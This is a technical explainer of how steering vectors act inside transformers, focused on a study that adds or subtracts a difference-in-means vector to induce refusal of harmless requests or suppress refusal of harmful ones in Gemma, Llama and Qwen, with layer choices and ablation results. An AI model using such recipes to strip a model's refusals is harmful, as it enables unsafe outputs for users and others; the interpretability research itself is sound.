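# How Steering Vectors Act Through Attention and MLP Layers

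## What a steering vector meets inside a transformer

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change the text it writes without changing its weights. The right vector can make a chat model refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also mentions output language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the behaviours that steering vectors can shift. Names for the technique include activation steering, activation addition and representation steering.

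Adding a steering vector to a transformer's activations is a single arithmetic step. The layers after that step turn the addition into different output words. They contain attention, which moves information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's information separately.

### The residual stream and one block

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 3,072 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing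 itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Content stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Write $h_i$ for the stream at token position $i$ as it enters a layer, or block. The block updates it in two steps:

$$m_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i)$$

$$h'_i = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i)$$

Attention at position $i$ uses only that position and earlier ones, while the MLP uses position $i$ alone. After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits them into contributions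 from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP.

The two equations leave out layer normalization, which divides the stream by its overall size before each attention or MLP layer. This rescales an added vector along with everything else, so doubling the vector's strength typically less than doubles its contribution to the next layer's input.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its result to the stream. A head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors per token: a query $q_i = h_i W_Q$ (what the token looks for), a key $k_j = h_j W_K$ (what it offers for matching) and a value $v_j = h_j W_V$ (what it passes on). Vectors here are rows, so the matrices stand on the right. The head then computes

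$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token has to attend less to the others.

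Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation separates into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, determines how much the head attends to each token. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes for each token it attends to. We can therefore ask whether steering changes which tokens a model attends to or what it moves from them, and hold one fixed while the other varies. Heads also work in small subspaces, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so a direction that strongly affects one head may barely affect another.

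An MLP layer is a collection of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(m) = \sum_u g\!\left(m \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u\right) w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$$

Neuron $u$ measures how far the stream points along its reading direction $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$, passes that number through a non-linear function $g$ (a simple one returns zero for negative inputs), multiplies its writing direction $w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$ by the result, and adds the product to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this to a memory and conjectures that each reading direction captures a pattern in the preceding text and each writing direction favours the tokens that tend to follow it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four neurons per dimension of the stream as the typical number.

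### Making the vector

Steering replaces the stream at a chosen layer and position with

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha s$$

where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in the stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder; adding $\alpha s$ then amounts to turning up one weight. The picture cannot be exactly right if the other weights are supposed to stay put. As Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, observe, a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more independent concepts than that must let some overlap, and a push along one will move others.

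The most common recipe for $s$ is difference-in-means. The researcher collects prompts $P^+$ that bring out the behaviour and prompts $P^-$ that do not, runs the model on both, records the stream at one layer and token position, and subtracts the averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{p \in P^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{p \in P^-} h(p)$$

Adding the vector with $\alpha = 1$ shifts an activation by the average difference between the two sets, and $\alpha = -1$ shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

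Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, followed this recipe to study refusal in three open models. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate vector at every layer for each formatting token between the user's request and the reply. They then scored the candidates on held-out prompts, discarded any that disturbed the model too much on harmless text, and chose the one that best induced refusal of harmless requests when added and best suppressed refusal of harmful ones when subtracted. The best layer and token had to be found by trial, and they differed between models: layer 15 and the last formatting token in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 and the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B, and layer 20 and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B.

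Gao and colleagues also build vectors from the first principal component of the activation differences (the direction along which the differences vary most) and from the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. Cheng and colleagues trained two further kinds by gradient descent on example responses. For the same behaviour at the same layer, their vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction).

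### Where to add it

Having made the vector, the researcher still has to choose which tokens receive it. Gao and colleagues compare four common choices, and for each they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to break down into nonsense or repetition:

| Steered positions | Breaking strength, Gemma 2B | Breaking strength, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
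| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every token, prompt and output | 3 | 3 |

The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so the figures for generated tokens might well be lower in longer text. Even so, the models tolerated a vector ten to sixteen times as strong on a single prompt token as on the whole prompt. A value of $\alpha$ from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another that steered different positions. Cheng and colleagues steered every token. The top two rows of the table cover prompt-only steering, and Zhu and Zhu study a similar method that steers a short span beginning at the last prompt token.

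In the third row, a vector applied only to generated tokens cannot change the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the last prompt position.

### Four routes through the next block

Suppose the researcher adds $\alpha s$ to the residual stream at every token after layer 15 of a longer model. Layer 16 then receives $h_i + \alpha s$ instead of $h_i$. Leaving normalization aside, the addition can affect the output in four ways.

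The query-key path runs through the attention weights. Both the query and the key now contain a trace of $s$, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(h_i + \alpha s)\,W_{QK}\,(h_j + \alpha s)^\top$$

which is the old score plus three new terms (before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$). If those terms differ from one $j$ to another, the head reads different tokens.

On the value path the weights can stay exactly as they were. What changes is the content that the head moves:

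$$\sum_j a_{ij}(h_j + \alpha s)W_{OV} = \sum_j a_{ij} h_j W_{OV} + \alpha\, s W_{OV}$$

Cheng and colleagues call the extra term, $sW_{OV}$, the steering value vector. It is the part of this head's output that comes from $s$ alone. It appears at full strength here because every token carries $s$ and the attention weights sum to one. If only some tokens carry $s$, the term is multiplied by the steered share, the fraction of the head's attention that falls on those tokens.

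In the MLP, the steering vector shifts the input of neuron $u$ by $\alpha\, s \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$, where $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$ is the neuron's reading direction. This shift can switch the neuron on or off, and it is zero when $s$ is perpendicular to $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$.

The remaining path is the direct output path. Layers only add to the stream, so $\alpha s$ remains in it after the last layer and contributes $\alpha\, s W_U$ to the logits without passing through any later layer. A vector added after the last layer can affect the logits only this way. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained such a vector to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and found that it mostly made the model more likely to open its answer with the word "To".

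A vector added to the residual stream acts through all four routes at once. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) contrasts this with adding a vector only to a head's queries, which at first changes only the attention scores. Luo et al. chose to study query steering partly because it is much easier to analyze.

Sinii and colleagues separated the routes in another way. They trained a vector for the second-to-last layer, so that only one block remained after it, and then added the vector at different points in that block. A vector added after the block's attention can act only through the MLP and the direct output path, and one added after the MLP can act only through the direct output path. Adding it to one head's query, key or value projection tests that projection by itself. In both models they examined, the vector kept more than half of its benefit when it was added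 after attention.

The effects of a steering vector are much harder to trace when it is added at a middle layer, because each component it affects can in turn affect later ones. What a head in layer 16 writes on the value path can change the activation of an MLP neuron in layer 17, whose output can shift a query in layer 20. Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with a connection from the output of each component to the input of each later one, and count the connections from the steering layer upward. Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 of them and Qwen 3 8B has 195,865.

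### What stays unchanged, and what the model stores

Layers 1 to 15 run before the vector is added, so their activations at that token match those of the unsteered model. They also match at other tokens as long as the text is the same, because attention in layer 10, for example, uses only the activations entering layer 10. The lower layers differ once the steered model picks a different word, because that word becomes the next input and every layer processes it. To keep this from affecting their comparison, Cheng and colleagues feed the same words to both models when they trace the vector's effect.

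The vector's effect also lasts beyond the token it is added to. A model generates one token at a time, and for each new token every head needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, later text cannot change those keys and values, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The cache holds a key and a value for each head, layer and past position, but no queries, since a query is used only for its own token.

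Suppose the vector is added only at the tenth prompt token. The cached keys and values of token 10 then differ from layer 16 upward. Token 11's own entries at layer 16 are normal, but its attention heads in that layer read token 10's altered entries, so its entries differ from layer 17 on. Every later token reads these altered entries too. Zhu and Zhu compare this to an ordinary written instruction, which also works through keys and values that later tokens read. They report that adding a vector to a short span, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout.

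### Direct and cumulative effect

Because earlier components' outputs feed into later ones, "the effect of $s$" on a component deep in the model can mean either its direct or its cumulative effect. The direct effect comes from the presence of $s$ in the component's own input. The cumulative effect also includes the changes that $s$ caused in earlier components and that reach this one through the residual stream.

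For example, a steering vector might be added before layers 16 and 17, where one neuron in layer 17 outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Without steering, the neuron's input is −1, so its output is 0. The vector directly raises the input by 0.5. It also changes layer 16's output, which raises the input by another 2. The steered neuron's input and output are therefore both 1.5, and the cumulative effect on its output is 1.5.

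To find the direct effect, Cheng and colleagues subtract $s$ from the component's input during a steered run, changing nothing else. In our example, this lowers the neuron's input from 1.5 to 1, so the direct effect is 0.5. One could also start from the unsteered run and add only $\alpha s$, but then the input rises from −1 to −0.5, the neuron's output stays at zero, and the direct effect is zero. Both procedures are reasonable, and they give different results because the neuron is non-linear. To find the cumulative effect, Cheng and colleagues use freezing. At each step, they run the model without steering, record its activations of one kind, and use them to replace the corresponding activations in the steered run. Freezing our neuron removes its entire output of 1.5.

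The same neuron shows why percentages from such experiments can add up to more than 100%. Removing $s$ from its input lowers its output by 0.5. Removing layer 16's change instead lowers the input to −0.5, so the neuron loses its entire output of 1.5. The two losses add up to 2.0, which is more than the total effect of 1.5.

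## Measuring how much each path carries

A steered model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To measure how much one path contributes to a reply, a researcher can block that path at every token as the model generates the reply, or take a finished reply and estimate how much each connection inside the model contributed to it. Cheng and colleagues did both for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

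### Blocking a path while the model writes

Freezing is a kind of activation patching, in which a researcher saves activations from one run of a model and writes them over the activations of another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual version, which compares two prompts. For example, the model runs on "The Colosseum is in" and on "The Louvre is in", and the researcher swaps activations between the runs to see which ones change the answer. With steering, both runs use the same prompt and differ only in the vector.

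To freeze the attention weights, Cheng and colleagues repeat three steps for every token of the reply:

1. Run the unsteered model on the prompt and the reply so far, and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run the steered model on the same text, with the saved weights in place of its own at every layer.
3. Add the steered run's most probable next token to the reply, and start again.

This blocks the query-key path and leaves the others open. Freezing the values takes the same three steps, but with value vectors saved instead of attention weights. The steering vector $s$ can then still change the attention weights, but the heads apply those weights to the value vectors from the unsteered model.

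The unsteered run in step 1 processes words that may exist only because of steering. If the reply has begun "I cannot", the saved attention weights come from an unsteered model continuing a text that begins "I cannot". Freezing therefore removes the vector's influence on attention but not the influence of words already written. This probably matters a good deal for refusal, since a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses. A path needed only after the opening would show almost no loss in this test.

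Subtracting the steering vector $s$ takes one run instead of two. To remove the steering value vectors, Cheng and colleagues subtract the normalized $s$ from the input to the value projection at every layer, while queries, keys and MLPs still receive it. For the MLPs, they subtract $s$ from each MLP layer's input. Both subtractions remove only direct effects.

### What each ablation cost

The researchers tested each ablation (the removal of one path) on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. They added the vector on harmless requests to make the model refuse and subtracted it on harmful ones to stop it refusing. The score is the share of replies counted as non-refusals, so successful steering gives a low score on harmless requests and a high one on harmful requests. For harmless requests, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". For harmful requests,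 a classifier judges whether the reply contains unsafe content.

| Condition | Gemma, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Average loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99% | 0% | 100% | 2% | |
| Steering, nothing blocked | 0% | 80% | 3% | 85% | |
| Attention weights frozen | 3% | 74% | 14% | 70% | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57% | 6% | 99% | 25% | 64.00 |
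| Steering value vectors removed | 35% | 20% | 89% | 47% | 47.00 |
| $s$ removed from MLP inputs | 29% | 57% | 53% | 9% | 45.17 |

The last column averages over both prompt sets and all three models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The first version of the study covered only the Gemma and Llama families and gave 8.75% for frozen attention weights. The three-model averages and the Gemma and Llama losses imply that Qwen's mean losses are roughly 9 points for attention weights, 49 for values, 32 for steering value vectors and 47 for the MLP inputs.

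The study reports these losses as percentages, but they are percentage points of the score. The losses are somewhat larger as shares of the steering effect. For example, steering raised Gemma's score on harmful requests by 80 points, and freezing the values removed 74 of those points, or over 90% of the effect.

With the attention weights frozen in every layer at once, Gemma lost 3 replies in 100 on one set and 6 on the other, which could easily be noise. Llama lost 11 and 15, which probably is not noise. So the steered models could refuse, or stop refusing, mostly without changing which tokens their attention heads read. The experiment did not measure how much steering changes the attention weights when they are not frozen, and they may change a lot without the reply depending on it.

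Freezing the values causes the largest average loss, 64.00, but this isn't directly comparable to the MLPs' 45.17, because freezing removes a cumulative effect while subtracting $s$ from the MLP inputs removes only a direct one. Subtracting $s$ on the value path also removes only the direct effect, and gives a loss of 47.00. The gap between the two subtractions was about nine points in the first version and is under two with Qwen included. This suggests that the direct effect of $s$ on MLPs matters about as much as its direct effect on values.

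The averages also hide a reversal in which path mattered more to Llama. On harmful requests, it lost 76 points when the MLPs no longer received $s$ and 60 when all of its values were frozen. On harmless requests, it lost 50 points when the MLPs no longer received $s$ and 96 when the values were frozen. The same vector in the same model can therefore depend on different paths. This may be due to whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector or to the kind of prompt, since the two changed together.

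These results cover one behaviour, refusal, and one steering layer per model, the one where the difference-in-means vector worked best. A vector added at a later layer, such as the reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for the second-to-last layer, would have fewer attention heads left to act through. Refusal may also be unusual. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because steering works so well on it, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may not carry over to other concepts.

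### Scoring every connection at once

Ablating a whole path doesn't show which heads or MLP layers within it produce its effect. Patching each connection between components separately, with a new model run each time, would identify them directly. That would take about three million runs for Gemma, with 358 replies to test on, and about seventy million for Qwen.

Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change for a tiny change in an input. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the method multiplies the change that steering made to $u$'s output by the gradient of the model's output with respect to $v$'s input. One backward pass gives the gradients for every connection.

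The estimate fails when the gradient at the unsteered input differs too much from the gradient on the way to the steered input. For example, a neuron might output whatever part of its input exceeds 1. Its input is 0 without steering. With steering, one earlier component supplies 0.7 and another supplies 0.6, so the input reaches 1.3 and the output is 0.3. A tiny change to an input of 0 has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero and both connections get a score of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes more generally that the score is small wherever the gradient is near zero, however much the activation matters.

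The remedy in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the steered setting the points have a simple meaning. They are runs of the same model on the same text with weaker versions of the vector. Cheng and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (u - u^*) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(\tfrac{t-0.5}{T}\,\alpha\right)$$

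where $u$ and $u^*$ are the component's outputs with and without steering, $T = 10$, and $m(\cdot)$ is the quantity to explain, measured with the vector at the strength in brackets. The strengths run from 5% of $\alpha$ to 95% in steps of 10%.

If our neuron's input grows in proportion to the strength, its values at the ten strengths are 0.065, 0.195 and so on up to 1.235. Only the last two exceed 1. The gradient is 1 at those two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. The two connections get scores of 0.14 and 0.12, which add up to 0.26, close to the true output of 0.3. More steps would bring the sum closer.

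Most earlier work applied such methods to a single predicted token. Cheng and colleagues extended them to whole replies:

1. Generate a steered and an unsteered reply to each prompt, and keep the pairs in which steering changed refusal to compliance or the reverse.
2. Feed the same finished reply to the steered and the unsteered model.
3. At each position, note the token that each run ranks first. If both choose the same token, skip the position.
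4. Where they differ, set $m$ to the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice, and score every connection.
5. Add up the scores over the positions that carry the vector, then average over the data.

For Gemma's difference-in-means vector, about 40,000 of some 154,000 positions remained after step 3. At the other three quarters, steering did not change the most probable token. The vector may still have changed the probabilities there, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a measure that compares the full distributions over next tokens. The connections selected with this measure explained the effect about equally well.

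It is less clear how far to trust individual scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the single-gradient version with real patching and reports a weak match, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and estimates about twice as large as the true effects. Averaging over ten strengths should be more accurate, but it is still an approximation. One practical check is to score the individual entries of the steering vector in the same way. When the researchers used these scores to choose which 94.9% of the entries in Gemma's vector to set to zero, only 6.5% of harmless requests got past refusal, compared with 87.5% when they chose the same number of entries at random and 48% when they chose the smallest. The scores evidently identify the entries that matter better than size alone does.

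### The circuits behind refusal steering

Sorting the connections by score gives a candidate circuit, a part of the model that might carry the behaviour by itself. Cheng and colleagues take the highest-scoring connections, drop any that do not lie on a route from the steering layer to the output, and add further ones until the circuit reaches the size they want. They then run the steered model with every connection outside the circuit held at its unsteered activations, and compute

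$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit steered, $m(M)$ is the difference with the whole model steered, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with no steering. If steering the whole model moves the difference from −4 to 6 and steering only the circuit moves it from −4 to 4.5, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%.

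The researchers set 85% as their threshold. Gemma reached it with 900 of its 8,790 connections (10%), Llama with 13,500 of 124,441 (11%) and Qwen with 16,100 of 195,865 (8%). They also ran the reverse test on Gemma and Llama, steering only the connections outside the circuit, and faithfulness stayed near zero at every circuit size. This test is more informative because it makes it unlikely that the rest of the model could also produce the effect. Both tests use next-token logits on text the researchers supplied, so neither shows that a model with only its circuit steered would write a fluent refusal from start to finish.

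Most of the strongest connections end at MLP or value inputs. The table shows the share that ends at each kind of input, for the top 100 connections in Gemma, the top 1,000 in Llama and the top 1,500 in Qwen.

| Input that the connection enters | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 0.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Attention key | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Attention value | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
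| MLP | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Final output layer | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

Queries and keys are rare among the highest-scoring connections, even though they account for most of the available ones. In Gemma, 69% of the connections that Cheng and colleagues score lead to a query or a key, but none of these ranks in the top 100. This result, from a different method, agrees with the small loss from freezing attention weights.

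MLPs look more important in this table than in the ablations, partly because the researchers treat each attention head as a separate component but each MLP layer, with its thousands of neurons, as a single one. A connection into an MLP layer therefore covers far more computation than a connection into one head's values, and tends to score higher. Cheng and colleagues did not break the MLP layers down further, and they list this as a limitation.

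In both models, most of the top connections carry changes that the steering vector caused in an earlier component, which is the cumulative effect. In Gemma, 24% of the top connections start at the steering layer itself, 48% at attention heads and 28% at MLPs. In Qwen, only 8% start at the steering layer.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies a related attribution to a different behaviour, in which a model reports that someone has injected a concept into its activations. Both attention and MLPs carried the signal, including in some layers well above the injection. The MLP in layer 38, directly after the injection, scored positively for several concepts, and the MLP in layer 45 scored strongly for nearly all of them. Among attention layers, 39 and 61 stood out.

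#### Three vectors, one circuit

Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma and Llama with their two trained vectors. One was trained to make example responses with the desired behaviour more probable, and the other was trained on pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without. These vectors and the difference-in-means vector point in quite different directions, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, measured as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that also appear in the other. When they compared a small circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the overlap was nearly complete.

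Overlap alone does not prove that the circuits do the same job. A swap experiment tested this by steering with one vector while leaving only another vector's circuit open, and most of the effect survived in every combination. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The three vectors are not independent, since the researchers used the difference-in-means vector to write some of the responses that trained the other two, and all three enter at the same layer. More importantly, random connections are a weak control. Some connections in a model may have a large effect whatever the vector, so a vector for an unrelated behaviour would be a better comparison. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) found signs of this in two small models, where the attention layers that carried a meaningful direction also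 carried random directions of the same size.

### Why the losses do not add up to 100

The four average losses in the ablation table sum to 165. Some of the excess over 100 is double counting, because the steering value vectors are part of the values. Without them the sum is still 118, even though none of the ablations blocked the direct output path. The order of the layers also adds to the excess. If a head in layer 16 writes something because of $s$ and an MLP in layer 17 responds to it, freezing the values removes both the head's contribution and the MLP's response.

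Non-linear neurons, like the one in the earlier example, raise the sum even when neither path feeds the other. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when its input exceeds 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. The value path supplies 0.7 and the MLP path supplies 0.6, for a total of 1.3, so the neuron outputs 1. Removing either path leaves an input of 0.6 or 0.7, so the neuron outputs 0. Each ablation removes the whole effect, so the losses sum to 200%.

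Now suppose each path supplies 1.2. The input is 2.4, and removing either path leaves 1.2, which is still above the threshold. Neither ablation reduces the effect, so the losses sum to zero, even though the entire effect came through these two paths. A researcher who looked only at the ablations would conclude that neither path matters.

This second case affects how to interpret the 8.83% for frozen attention weights. A small loss could mean that the query-key path carries little, or that other paths also supply what it carries. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend distinguishing two directions of patching. Putting unsteered activations into a steered run, as freezing does, tests which paths are necessary for the effect, while putting steered activations into an unsteered run tests which are sufficient. If two paths must both be present, the first kind of patching finds them and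 the second misses them. If the two paths are redundant, the second finds them and the first misses them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, 2025) adds a case in which contributions sum, and combines both directions of patching to distinguish the three cases.

For the query-key path, the matching experiment would be to give an unsteered model a steered model's attention weights and see whether it refuses. The attribution results partly substitute for this, because Cheng and colleagues scored connections both for moving the unsteered model towards steered behaviour and for moving the steered model away from it. Few queries or keys ranked highly on the combined data, which makes redundancy a less likely explanation.

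Models can also compensate for an ablation while it happens. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. They cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of what was lost. The ablation would then measure only about 30% of the original head's effect.

Effects that spread over many layers cause a similar problem. *Steering Awareness* (2025) measures the same behaviour, a model's ability to detect that someone is steering it. Freezing the attention outputs of layers 29 and 30 only partly reduced detection, and eliminating it required freezing all of layers 29 to 41. But detection also returned to the baseline when layers 29 and 30 could still change in response to steering and the change was blocked from travelling any further. Neither the early layers nor the later ones were sufficient, so a loss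 measured at one layer would be a poor guide to the whole effect.

Blocking two paths together as well as separately resolves much of this. Shu did so with small edits to a direction that represents relations between entities, such as which of two people has which colour. The edits went into a middle layer, and Shu measured how strongly they changed the model's preference for the colour of the person asked about. Four versions of the run are needed: one with nothing blocked, one with a chosen set of late attention layers held at their unedited outputs, one with a set of late MLPs held, and one with both held. If $\beta_0$, $\beta_A$, $\beta_M$ and $\beta_{AM}$ are the four effects, then

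$$\begin{aligned}
\text{neither set} &= \beta_{AM} \\
\text{attention only} &= \beta_M - \beta_{AM} \\
\text{MLPs only} &= \beta_A - \beta_{AM} \\
\text{both sets} &= \beta_0 - \beta_A - \beta_M + \beta_{AM}
\end{aligned}$$

The four quantities always add up to the total effect, $\beta_0$. In Llama 3.2 1B, the total effect was −7.4 thousandths of a logit per unit of edit. In the same units, routes through attention alone contributed −12.7 and routes through both sets contributed +6.0. The other two quantities were −0.7 and about −0.1.

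Separate ablations would have given odd results for this model. Holding the attention layers fixed leaves an effect of about −0.75, a loss of 90%. Holding the MLPs fixed leaves −13.4, so the effect grows by 80%, because the paths that pass through both attention layers and MLPs had been reducing it. The two losses, 90% and −80%, sum to only 10%.

The same arithmetic distinguishes the two toy neurons. When the paths supply 0.7 and 0.6, the term for both is +1 and the single-path terms are zero. When each supplies 1.2, the single-path terms are 1 each and the term for both is −1. In these examples, a positive term for both means that the effect requires both paths, and a negative one means that the paths duplicate each other. Strictly, these terms measure how much each path carries only for very small edits like Shu's. For a full-strength steering vector, the term for both also includes whatever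 the non-linearities add.

Cheng and colleagues blocked one path per run, so that term cannot be calculated from their table. Finding it for refusal would require one more condition that freezes the values and removes $s$ from the MLP inputs in the same run.

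## What attention heads carry from steered tokens

Freezing attention weights weakened refusal steering much less than freezing values did. This is partly because, when every token carries the steering vector $s$, each attention head adds the same vector to its output whichever tokens it attends to. Freezing the attention weights therefore cannot remove that addition.

### Why the attention weights drop out

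Take a head that can attend to three tokens, and follow its output along a single direction, such as the one that raises the logit of "sorry". With all its attention on the first token, the head would write 2. On the second it would write 1, and on the third 0. Steering adds 3 to each, which makes them 5, 4 and 3. The head's output is the average of the three numbers, weighted by attention:

| Attention weights | Output without steering | Output with steering | Added by steering |
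|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The second pattern reverses the first, and the outputs differ accordingly. The added amount does not, because any weights that sum to one give the same average of three equal numbers. In symbols,

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\alpha s W_{OV} = \alpha s W_{OV} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = \alpha s W_{OV}$$

Steering can also change the weights themselves. Suppose it moves this head from the first pattern to the second. The output then goes from 1.6 to 3.4, a rise of 1.8. If $a_{ij}$ are the old weights and $a'_{ij}$ the new ones, the change is

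$$\Delta\,\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,h_j W_{OV} + \alpha s W_{OV}$$

The first term comes from the query-key path. Here it is −1.2, because the head now attends less to the token that can contribute the most. The second comes from the value path and is still 3. There is no interaction term, because the new weights also sum to one. The kind of interaction that made the ablation losses hard to add up therefore arises not within a single head but in later layers, which process both changes. A researcher can set the two terms separately by steering a head's queries and values with different vectors, as in *DISCO* (2025).

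All of this assumes that every token the head can attend to carries the same vector, which is not the case in prompt-only steering.

### What normalization changes

The derivation above leaves out normalization, as does the one that Sinii and colleagues give. Cheng and colleagues put it back. Their three models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's stream by the root mean square of its entries (a measure of its overall size) and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If $\gamma$ is the list of learned weights and $c_j = 1/\mathrm{RMS}(h_j + \alpha s)$ is the scale for token $j$, the added term becomes

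$$\alpha \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, c_j\Big)\,(s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The last part, $(s \odot \gamma)W_{OV}$, is the full form of the steering value vector. It is the same at every position and for every prompt. The sum in brackets is an average of the tokens' scales, weighted by attention, so the attention weights do come back, but only as a positive number that sets the size of the term.

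If the three tokens in the earlier example had scales of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, the average scale would be 0.90 under the first attention pattern and 0.54 under the second. The head would then add 2.70 or 1.62, instead of 3 under both patterns. A head that attends mostly to tokens with very large activations therefore carries less of $s$. Some models also normalize the output of the attention layer, which rescales the term again and multiplies its entries by a second set of learned weights. The term's direction still does not depend on the prompt.

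Normalization also shrinks the token content that the head carries, since a large $\alpha$ makes the stream larger and so lowers $c_j$. The steering term stops growing, because $\alpha c_j$ levels off at $1/\mathrm{RMS}(s)$. In the limit, the head would write nearly the same thing at every position, whatever the text. This may be part of why very strong vectors produce nonsense.

### Reading steering value vectors as words

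A steering value vector depends only on $s$ and the model's weights, so a researcher can compute it without running a prompt. Gemma 2 2B has 88 such vectors, one for each head from the steering layer upward.

To interpret them, Cheng and colleagues use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from the middle of a model by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if the vector had reached the output, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A positive scale factor doesn't change the ranking, so each head has one list that holds for every prompt. They apply the lens to the heads with the highest importance scores in their attribution analysis. The examples below come from Gemma's vector trained on example responses and Llama's difference-in-means vector.

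| Model | Vector | Among its top 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | The steering vector itself | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Newt" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 15, head 2 | "seriously", "NEVER", "rarely" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 16, head 1 | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 22, head 1 | "integrity", "honesty", "subversive" |
| Llama 3.2 3B | The steering vector itself | "istan", "Raymond", "slang" |
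| Llama 3.2 3B | Layer 14, head 3 | "ethics", "forbidden", "prohibited" |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Layer 14, head 19 | "forfeiture", "victim", "Criminal" |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Layer 15, head 15 | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" |

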